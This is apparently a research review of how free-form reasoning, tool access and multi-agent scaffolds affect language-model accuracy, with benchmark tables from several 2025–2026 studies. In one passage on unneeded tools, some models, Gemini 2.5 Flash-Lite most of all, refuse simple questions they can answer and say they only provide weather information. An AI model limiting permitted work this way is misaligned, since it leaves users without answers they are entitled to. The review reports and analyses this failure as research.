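In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) report that free-form reasoning steps greatly reduced one small model's performance. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). The base versions had only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned versions had also learned to follow requests. The researchers presented each problem either unchanged or with the comment "Think step by step before implementing" at the top. They then repeated the HumanEval test on larger Qwen models.

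| Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval | Direct | "Think step by step" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5 billion | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Base, 7 billion | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 |
| Base, 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |

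The same comment helped the smallest base model but hurt its instruction-tuned version. At 7 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version no longer did worse with the comment, and neither version of DeepSeek-Coder changed significantly. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek model wrote only two more tokens on average when told to think, which shows that it did not follow the comment. Its result is therefore not evidence that reasoning made no difference.

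Part of the loss came from a 512-token limit on replies. The comment lengthened the small instruction-tuned Qwen model's average reply from 227 to 339 tokens and raised the share of cut-off replies from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off programs passed, and Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that the cut-offs explain about a third of the loss. Among replies that finished, accuracy still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%, so the instruction also seems to have made the code worse.

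On half of the HumanEval problems, the same model scored 47.6% when answering directly, 34.1% with "think step by step" and 48.8% with "plan your solution before coding", so planning itself probably didn't cause the drop. The base model's gain also seems to have little to do with reasoning. On the same problems, its score rose from 4.9% to 15.9% with "think step by step", but to 22.0% with "use type hints throughout". Almost any sensible comment may have helped it predict that a finished function would follow.

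#### Choosing a prompt from the model's activations

Ghoshal and colleagues also used a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. In all four small models, by the fourth layer at the latest, a probe detected with over 90% accuracy whether the prompt contained the instruction to think. This worked equally well whether the instruction helped, hurt or did nothing. The prompts with and without the instruction differ by a visible line of text, so the finding mainly rules out that some models fail to register the instruction.

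A second probe, intended for practical use, read the third layer's values for a plain prompt and predicted which of 12 prompt styles would produce a working program. This took 84 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds to write the code. For the small instruction-tuned Qwen model on HumanEval, the probe's choices scored 53.7%, compared with 34.1% for always asking for steps and 56.1% for always writing "as an expert Python programmer". The best single style beat the probe in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, although most of the gaps were too small to be reliable. Choosing the best style for each problem would have scored 78.0% in the HumanEval case, so a better method could still improve the score considerably.

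### Plans from a stronger model

The most favorable evidence for planning comes from *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). They tested six models, from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to GPT-5, on six Python benchmarks. The free-form condition only added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the other conditions, the model that wrote the code received reasoning from a different model. GPT-5 mini wrote two kinds of plan, one divided into subtasks and one structured as an outline, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote long free-form reasoning.

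This table averages the individual scores over the six models:

| Benchmark | Direct | "Step by step" | Subtask plan | Outline | R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 56.6% | 55.2% | 55.4% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| HumanEval | 86.3% | 83.9% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| OpenEval | 47.6% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| MHPP | 39.0% | 40.1% | 56.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
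| BigCodeBench | 26.1% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| All six | 53.8% | 52.0% | 57.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

Jin and colleagues put the average gain from structured methods at 5–12%, but the average gains in these scores are smaller, at 3.9 percentage points for subtask plans and 2.8 for outlines. Most of the improvement comes from MHPP, a set of 210 handwritten problems with long descriptions. Without it, the average gain would be 1.1 points for subtask plans and 0.1 for outlines.

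Difficulty alone doesn't explain where plans helped. BigCodeBench was even harder for these models than MHPP, yet plans lowered accuracy on it. Its tasks require many different calls to software libraries, and a plan that outlines loops and conditions doesn't specify which functions to call or what arguments they take. R1's reasoning did help there, but it took 2,000 to 7,000 tokens, compared with 200 to 700 for a plan.

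The average loss from "step by step" came almost entirely from the two Qwen3 models. Both fell from 31.8% to 14.2% on BigCodeBench, and both scored 86.0% on HumanEval. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to get identical scores, so a shared problem, perhaps in extracting code from their replies, may have caused some of the loss. The other four models had small gains and losses that nearly cancelled out.

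#### Who writes the plan

Subtask plans raised GPT-3.5's average score by 9.5 points and GPT-5's by 1.2. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger models having already learned to reason internally. But GPT-3.5 received plans from a much stronger model, which may have solved the hardest part of the problem for it, whereas GPT-5 received plans from a smaller model from its own family. GPT-5 may also have done hidden reasoning before its "direct" answers. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can use a strong model's plan, but it doesn't measure how much the weak model would gain from planning for itself.

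Another experiment varied the quality of the plan but not its layout, using versions of the HumanEval problems in 12 programming languages. Average accuracy was about 72% with no plan, 77% with plans from GPT-5 mini and 69% with plans from a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model. The poor plans lowered accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5 did best with no plan, losing about 1.4 points with the good plans and more with the poor ones. The good plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens instead of 150, so some of their advantage may come from the extra detail.

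A model can start from a sound plan and still write code that fails. Jin and colleagues gave the same outlines to a smaller and a larger model from the same family. In the 174 cases where only one of them succeeded, it was the larger model about two-thirds of the time. Most of the failures were mistakes with data types or boundaries, such as reading past the end of a list. In about a fifth, the reasoning was right but the code didn't carry it out. On a problem about simplifying fractions, for example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model called a library function for the greatest common divisor but didn't import the library, while the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a simpler program that ran correctly.

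### Simple problems and routing

If plans help mainly on hard problems, a system could save computation by planning only for those. RoutingGen, from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, uses the small model Qwen3-8B to classify each problem as simple or complex. For simple problems, the coding model sees three solved examples and writes the program immediately. For complex ones, it writes the required inputs and outputs, then the main idea of the algorithm with an estimate of its running time, before writing the program.

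The argument for routing is that structured plans make models overthink simple tasks. On the MBPP-ET problems that GPT-4o had labeled simple, DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.95% directly and 56.91% with an outline of the 2023 kind, which it wrote for itself. This is a large loss, but the results on the other problems suggest that simplicity didn't cause it:

| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | With outline | Difference |
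|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-ET, simple | 65.95% | 56.91% | −9.0 |
| MBPP-ET, complex | 46.56% | 42.19% | −4.4 |
| HumanEval-ET, simple | 82.82% | 85.38% | +2.6 |
| HumanEval-ET, complex | 73.49% | 77.67% | +4.2 |

Outlines hurt on both kinds of MBPP-ET problem and helped on both kinds of HumanEval-ET problem, though the label affected the size of the change. One possible reason is that many MBPP problems are a single sentence, while HumanEval problems usually include examples of the expected output. To outline a one-sentence problem, the model has to guess the missing details, and it may then follow a wrong guess when it writes the code. The study didn't test this explanation. It also limited outlines to 300 tokens, which may have cut some of them short, but the same limit applied on HumanEval.

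The labels are debatable. Qwen3-8B labeled matching brackets as simple but checking whether a list is sorted as complex. Its labels differed from GPT-4o's on 23% of the problems in both HumanEval and MBPP. Still, switching between the two classifiers changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, one of the models that wrote the code, by only about half a point.

Routing still worked well. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 63.1% on MBPP-ET, the same as direct answers, while planning for every problem scored 56.3%. On HumanEval it scored 91.8%, close to the 92.1% from always planning and well above the 85.6% from direct answers. Across all models, it used 46% fewer tokens than systems that always plan, though a system that never plans would use even fewer.

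The choice of direct baseline made an even bigger difference for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Three examples containing only problems and finished code raised its HumanEval score from 46.0% to 72.7%, while outlines, which also came with examples, raised it to 70.8%. The examples apparently helped by showing the model what kind of reply was wanted, so the large gain with outlines may not have come from reasoning.

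### Trained reasoning in code and bug fixing

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, avoid the problem of borrowed plans by turning reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the model must write a function that solves a problem and a second function that reuses it to solve a harder one. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects, and the researchers could use 328 of them. They ran every task five times in each mode.

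| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Typical reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 tokens |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 tokens |

The gain on MBPP Pro could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On HumanEval Pro, reasoning improved the score in all five runs. On BugsInPy, it more than doubled the number of bugs fixed, but only from about 11 to 26. The model had one attempt at each bug and couldn't run the tests and try again, as a software-engineering agent would, so these low scores are weak evidence of how well such agents fix bugs.

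Trained reasoning raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks, unlike prompting small models to think step by step. But whether a model used reasoning was a less useful guide to which model to choose. R1-Distill-Llama, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote about 1,450 tokens of reasoning per MBPP Pro task and scored 65.7%, below Qwen3-32B with reasoning off.

#### What the model does while it reasons

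Huang and colleagues also labeled passages from 104 reasoning texts by purpose. In code generation, 43% of passages were devoted to choosing or developing a method and 34% to checking it. The texts often alternated between the two, which a model writing code directly has no space to do. In bug fixing, 46% of passages, the largest share, were devoted to finding the fault, and only 5% to checking the repair.

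Much of the reasoning that models write before code may be unnecessary. On a HumanEval Pro problem that asks for the two closest numbers in a list, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct 12-line solution of 103 tokens. The reasoning already contained the complete function, and 2,923 of its tokens were spent revising code.

To test how much of the reasoning mattered, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write programs from stored reasoning texts, either cut short or, as a control, in full, with its own reasoning turned off. Its accuracy on HumanEval Pro was 76.8% with all of its own earlier reasoning, 74.2% with the first half and 72.0% with the first quarter. None of the losses was statistically significant for any of the four reasoning models tested. But HumanEval Pro has only 164 problems, and three of the four models lost between 1.6 and 3.1 points when half the text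 was missing, so a small real loss is quite possible.

Stopping models soon after their first complete piece of code, rather than at a fixed point, helped some and hurt others, perhaps because later checking would sometimes have corrected that first draft. The models rarely repeated themselves enough for a rule based on repetition to stop them early.

### SQL, pandas and other languages

A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, describes the result, and the database works out the steps. In pandas, a Python library for handling tables, the programmer writes the steps one by one. Written reasoning might therefore help more with pandas than with SQL, or work best when its form matches the code.

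In *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step reasoning in code generation on 304 database questions, each phrased three ways. Six model configurations wrote SQL and pandas code either directly or after eight reasoning steps in English, SQL fragments, Python fragments or pseudocode. Matching the form of the reasoning to the target language did not reliably help. None of the 252 comparisons with direct generation, some of which used deliberately useless prompts, showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

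The steps may still have had an effect, because each comparison rests on 304 questions, too few to detect a change of a few points reliably. For the original phrasings, steps raised accuracy across the six configurations by an average of 1.6 points in SQL and 0.6 points in pandas. The system could also make up to two repairs after a failure, such as a program that would not run, so some direct programs may have recovered from mistakes that planning would have prevented. The steps reliably added tokens and usually added time.

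One of the useless prompts was a reasoning-like text with its words in random order. With the original phrasings of the questions, this scrambled text beat direct generation by 1.4 points, slightly more than coherent English reasoning did. When the questions used less technical language, it improved SQL accuracy by 5.2 points. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from any change to the prompt that mentions the right tables and operations. The content of reasoning may still matter, because the models usually wrote eight or more steps of their own after the scrambled text.

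Built-in reasoning had a clearer effect, which did depend on the target language. Turning it on raised the accuracy of Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google, from 19.7% to 26.3% on pandas without visible steps, but only from 36.2% to 37.8% on SQL. Of the 16 significant differences between reasoning on and off, 15 involved Gemma 4, mostly on pandas. The other was a 7.9-point loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SQL when the prompt contained reasoning about a different question.

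The gain on pandas fits the idea that reasoning helps when the programmer has to specify the order of operations. It may also just reflect the lower starting point, since every configuration was worse at pandas than at SQL.

Jin and colleagues suggest another distinction, between statically typed languages, which fix each variable's type before the program runs, and dynamically typed ones, which don't. Subtask plans helped somewhat more in statically typed languages, by about 7 points compared with 5. But the differences among the statically typed languages were much larger. Plans raised average accuracy by 11.7 points in Swift and lowered it by 2.9 in Go.

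## Tools the model does not need

Reasoning adds only text that the model writes itself, whereas a tool adds text from outside. The tool's output may contain a fact the model lacks or the result of a multiplication it can't do, but it may also be wrong or empty. If the model can answer a question alone, calling a tool may only waste time, or the result may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Making a tool available can also change the answer, even if the model never calls it.

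### The tool overuse rate

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, proposed a measure of needless calls. Let α be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools. Let β be the share of those same questions on which it calls at least one tool when it has access to them. The tool overuse rate is

O = α × β.

On GSM8K, the overuse rate was 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% for Mistral 7B. Part of this gap comes from α, since Llama solved 82% of the problems without tools and Mistral only 51%, which left Mistral fewer chances to make a needless call. Dividing O by α gives a β of roughly 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. On harder problems adapted from MATH, Mistral's overuse rate was again much lower (12.5%, compared with 35.6%), but its β was slightly higher (about 72%, compared with 67%). A low overuse rate can therefore simply mean that a model is weak.

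The rate also depends on what counts as being able to answer, since a single right answer may be luck. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. This table shows both kinds of mistake as shares of all questions:

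| | Arithmetic, needless call | Arithmetic, missed call | TruthfulQA, needless call | TruthfulQA, missed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

In six of the eight cases, missed calls were more common than needless ones. The strict criterion inflates the number of missed calls, because a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as needing a tool. Still, the results show that models underuse tools as well as overuse them, and that the same model can err in opposite directions on arithmetic and factual questions.

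### Calls that only cost time

Many needless tool calls barely change accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.5 tool calls per GSM8K problem and scored 83.2%, compared with 82.3% without tools.

Qian and colleagues also gave two early agent programs, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 problems that GPT could solve without tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to the file system, where it sometimes saved results redundantly. AgentGPT made 16 calls, in one case to a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. The programs took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

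### Results that replace a right answer

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. The tools raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, whose tasks often require searching or opening files, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.9% on the science questions in GPQA.

A five-point loss on GPQA is only ten questions and could be chance. However, tools also lowered the model's GPQA score when it could reason first, from 50.0% to 45.5%. The larger Qwen3-32B lost 6.5 points without reasoning and 1.0 with it. Chance is a less likely explanation because scores fell in all four comparisons. Qwen3-32B's loss of only 1.0 point with reasoning suggests that reasoning can help a stronger model use tools more selectively.

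The researchers describe two cases in which tools kept Qwen3-8B from answering correctly. In one, the model could recall the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a different value, and the model's code calculated the answer from the wrong one. In the other, every search for an obscure historical fact returned nothing and the model gave no answer, although it had answered correctly without tools. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

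*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search makes a good answer worse. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b describe 500 people, places and other entities mentioned in real chat logs, once without search and once with a required search. A judge model rated the factual accuracy of each description as low, middle or high. Search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that were rated low or middle without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that were already rated high.

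Searching every time was still better for this model than never searching, because 154 descriptions improved and 56 declined. But the saturation argument applies here too. If search improved weak descriptions and worsened good ones at the same rates, it would worsen more than it improved for any model that already did well on more than about 57% of them. GPT-5.5, which was much stronger without search, gained almost nothing from it, scoring 0.85 without search and 0.86 when required to search. Choosing the better of the two descriptions for each entity would have given 0.94, though some of that gain is luck, since the better of two attempts usually beats a single attempt even if search makes no difference.

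Even a tool that never makes a mistake can lower accuracy if the model uses it badly. On GSM-Hard, Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator for 97% of the problems and scored 2%. When limited to calls on 20% of the problems, it scored 14%.

Stronger models can also lose accuracy on easy problems when they have a tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on GSM8K with and without a Python interpreter. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the interpreter.

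| | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Six models tested through commercial services | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Four models trained to reason with tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| Six other open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% |

The method exaggerates both effects because it uses the same eight attempts without the tool to sort the problems and to calculate the scores without the tool. On any second test, a model would tend to score lower on problems that were classed as simple through good luck and higher on those classed as complex through bad luck. This probably explains little of GPT-5.2's drop from 99.3% to 95.0% on simple problems, since a score of 99.3% means that very few of them could have been classed as simple by luck.

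GPT-5.2 called the interpreter in only about one in ten attempts. If the calls alone caused its loss, around 40% of the attempts that included a call must have failed. Or the tool's presence may also have changed some answers when the model didn't use it.

### Tools that change answers without being called

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten domains, and gave each domain one narrow tool. In every pair, one question called for the tool and the other was a simple question on the same subject that the tool could not answer. The weather tool, for example, looked up current conditions. One question asked for the weather in Paris, and the other asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

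Six models answered the simple questions under three conditions: with no tool, with the unnecessary tool available, and with the tool available after the model had used it for the other question in the pair. Each simple question was worded the same way in all three conditions, so the first condition established that the model could answer it. The researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged tool use. The first three columns show the share of simple questions answered correctly in each condition, and the last shows how often the model called the tool in the second condition.

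| | No tool | Tool available | Tool available, after an earlier call | Called the unnecessary tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% |
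| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 69.5% | 24.6% |

Tool calls cannot explain most of Flash-Lite's losses. It failed on 76.6% of the questions but called the tool on only 7.8%, so it failed on at least 68.8% without a call. It could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool as a limit on which questions it should answer.

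Llama's losses probably have a different cause. It called the tool for every question that needed it but answered only 35.0% of those questions correctly, so it may have had general trouble turning a tool's output into an answer.

Of the 2,945 questions that models answered correctly without a tool, they got 1,056 wrong when the tool became available. After an earlier tool call, they got 410 of these right again, but missed another 232 that they had answered correctly without that call. Models tended to make more of these errors when the tool's function was closer to the question. The median model got 91% right in the measurement domain but only 37% in indefinite integration, where the tool computed definite integrals.

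Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction explaining that tools were optional and did not limit which questions the model could answer. This raised the average for simple questions from 63.5% to 88.0%. Flash-Lite reached only 64.4%, but the other five models scored above 83%. On questions that did need the tool, the instruction lowered gpt-oss-20b's tool use from 94.4% to 72.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 95.4% to 86.8%, but raised Llama's accuracy from 35.0% to 87.2%.

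The experiment ran each question once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers, including its own. Neither weakness could plausibly account for a 76-point drop. It is less clear how widely the effect applies. Each model had only one tool, always on the same subject as the question, and this may have made the model act like a specialized assistant. An assistant with 20 varied tools might not behave this way. Also, none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

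#### Irrelevant-tool tests

A standard test of tool use offers a model only irrelevant tools and checks whether it calls any. Zeng and colleagues report that on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's version of this test, leading models scored 80.2% on average and open models 62.5%. The leading models therefore called an irrelevant tool about one time in five, and the open models more than one time in three.

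Such a test misses the failure that Paturi and colleagues found, because a model can pass by neither using the tool nor answering the question. Flash-Lite avoided the unnecessary tool more than 92% of the time but answered fewer than a quarter of the questions. Testers therefore also need to grade the answer and compare it with the one the model gives when it has no tool.

### Why models overuse tools

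Zeng and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that models misjudge what they can do without tools. They had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, then compared the success rate on each problem with the number of tool calls the model made when it had access. Models did not consistently make fewer calls on problems they solved more often unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, where using them tended to lower its accuracy. On problems it almost never solved unaided, it often failed to call a tool at all.

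The second cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer. In a simple model of the decision, a call is worthwhile if

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ/R) × extra cost,

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If training ignores cost, λ is zero, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies another call. During this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on competition mathematics. The rule explains calls that add almost nothing. It doesn't explain calls that lower accuracy, which suggest that the model has misjudged the tool or itself.

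To test this explanation, the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a right answer for each tool call. A right answer with no calls earned 1, and any wrong answer earned −1. If p is the chance of being right without a tool and q the chance with one call, the expected rewards are 2p − 1 and 1.95q − 1, so the call raises the expected reward only if q is more than about 1.026 times p. For a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, the call has to raise accuracy above 82%. If the model solves a problem more than 97.5% of the time without a tool, a call can't raise the expected reward. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls across three mathematics benchmarks fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by about one point.

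### What it costs to suppress calls

Telling a model to use fewer tools is much simpler than retraining it, but the model then skips some calls it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark for measuring this effect. Its tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and tracing procedures such as computer programs, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about an invented organization that appears only in the tool's documents. Without tools, six Qwen and Llama models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

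With tools and no instruction about when to use them, the models overused them. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing calls and divided the loss in accuracy by the number of calls saved. This table shows how many right answers the models lost, on average, for every 100 calls they avoided:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
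| Prompt calls tools expensive | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| Same prompt, but model first reasons about whether it needs a tool | 8.8 | 19.1 | 34.7 |
| Prompt forbids tools | 25.2 | 36.9 | 60.4 |
| Probe decides | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

Models told in the prompt that tools were expensive lost nearly three times as many right answers per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. They lost some on easy tasks too, because they could not solve all of them without tools. But Llama 3.3 70B made 22% fewer calls with this prompt, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%.

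Having models reason about whether they needed a tool reduced the cost only on easy tasks. With this step, the two Llama models described the calls they intended to make but almost never produced a valid one. Even when nothing discouraged tool use, the step lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%.

These losses, like GPT-5 mini's gains from search on BrowseComp-Plus, are a strong argument against removing tools altogether.

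### Estimating what the model can do alone

Suppose a search tool leads to the right answer 80% of the time. It helps with a question the model would otherwise get right 30% of the time, and hurts with one the model would otherwise get right 95% of the time. To decide well when to search, the model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of answering correctly without searching.

A model's internal values can give a better estimate of whether it needs a tool than asking the model does. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from these values at the end of the prompt, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model could solve alone and one that it couldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it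 needed a tool.

The probe did moderately better than asking the model whether it could solve the task alone. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when asked. The probe needed 900 labeled examples but added less than a millisecond per task. Across the six models, it reduced tool calls by an average of 0.48 per task and accuracy by an average of only 1.7 points, though accuracy fell 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

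The probe may partly detect how hard a question looks rather than what the particular model can do. Trillion-scale multiplications and invented names are easy to recognize. A second probe, trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, did almost as well at one setting, with 82.2% accuracy and 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original. On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, where such clues are weaker, probes trained on each benchmark ranked pairs correctly only 64–84% of the time. They halved searches on HotpotQA without lowering accuracy, but on Natural Questions they cut searches by only 6% and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for each benchmark after seeing the results, so these figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance.

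Knowing that a model needs a tool doesn't establish that the tool will help. Wu and colleagues used a similar probe to decide when Mistral Small 3.1 should call a tool. In the entity task, the model had never searched on its own. With the probe, it searched for 73% of the entities, which raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79. On GSM-Hard, the probe increased calculator use from 5% to 43% of problems, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. To predict whether a tool will help, a probe must anticipate both what the tool will return and how well the model will use it, and the probes they tried to train for this were unreliable.

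A model's internal values can also contain a clear signal of whether a tool is needed that has little effect on whether the model calls one. Cheng and colleagues found that most of the mismatches in their study arose between the internal signal and the decision to call, though a model may not use a signal that a probe can read. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model that called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, including a Wikipedia search for "hi". A single direction in its internal values almost perfectly separated messages that needed a tool from those that didn't. Subtracting that direction reduced the needless calls to 126. But when the developers combined the subtraction with their existing hand-written rules for tool use, the number of usable replies rose only from 91 to 93 out of 159, and they left the subtraction out of the released system.

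## Agent scaffolds and multi-agent systems

Besides tools, a scaffold can add planning steps, memory, checks on the model's work or other agents. A common argument is that scaffolds lose their value as models improve. This argument depends on three claims: that the scaffold supplies an ability the model lacks, that a stronger model has this ability itself, and that the scaffold then adds only overhead and errors.

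The argument applies to some scaffolds more than others. A planning step may become redundant once a model plans well unprompted. But a model can't learn a customer's current account balance from training, so a scaffold that fetches the balance stays useful however strong the model becomes. Teams of agents fall between these cases because they may make up for poor planning or checking, but can also work in parallel or handle more material than one agent can read.

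### One agent against four kinds of team

If the argument is right, teams should help weak models and hurt strong ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
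- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, the agents exchange messages over several rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

Every system had the same tools and the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task, so a team had to pay for its messages out of that budget. The single agent also had tools and worked in a loop, which means that the study does not test direct answers. These are average scores across models, with whole numbers calculated from the relative changes in the paper:

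| | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
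| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8% (28.2 percentage points), for centralized teams in finance. The largest loss was 70.0% (39.8 points), for independent teams on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

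These results roughly fit the argument. On each of the three benchmarks where single agents scored below 40%, at least one kind of team beat the single agent, though only barely on Terminal-Bench. On two of the other three benchmarks, no team beat the single agent.

But finance and PlanCraft tasks differ in structure as well as difficulty. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, and every agent could already see the inventory. In finance, a single agent skimmed news and company filings one after the other, while a team had separate agents study the news, the filings and the company's operations. This difference in structure could explain much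 of the contrast, regardless of how strong the models are.

A better test holds the task fixed and changes the model. Kim and colleagues varied team size and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. This result also fits the argument, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### The 45% threshold

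Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a system's score from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect of adding agents is then proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z.

This is zero at z = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a single-agent score of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that score and hurt above it.

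The threshold's position is very uncertain. The first number, 0.040, has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying only this number across that range moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number looks much more reliable (p = 0.004), but the 260 results behind it come from only six benchmarks, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for this.

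Two related findings still hold after that correction. Systems score higher on tasks where a single agent does well, but this does not show whether a team helps. Errors passed between agents also seem to do more damage on those tasks (p = 0.030), which supports the argument more directly. The version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

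On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark whether the best team would beat a single agent. However, each combination used only 20 tasks, and the regression behind the threshold included both benchmarks.

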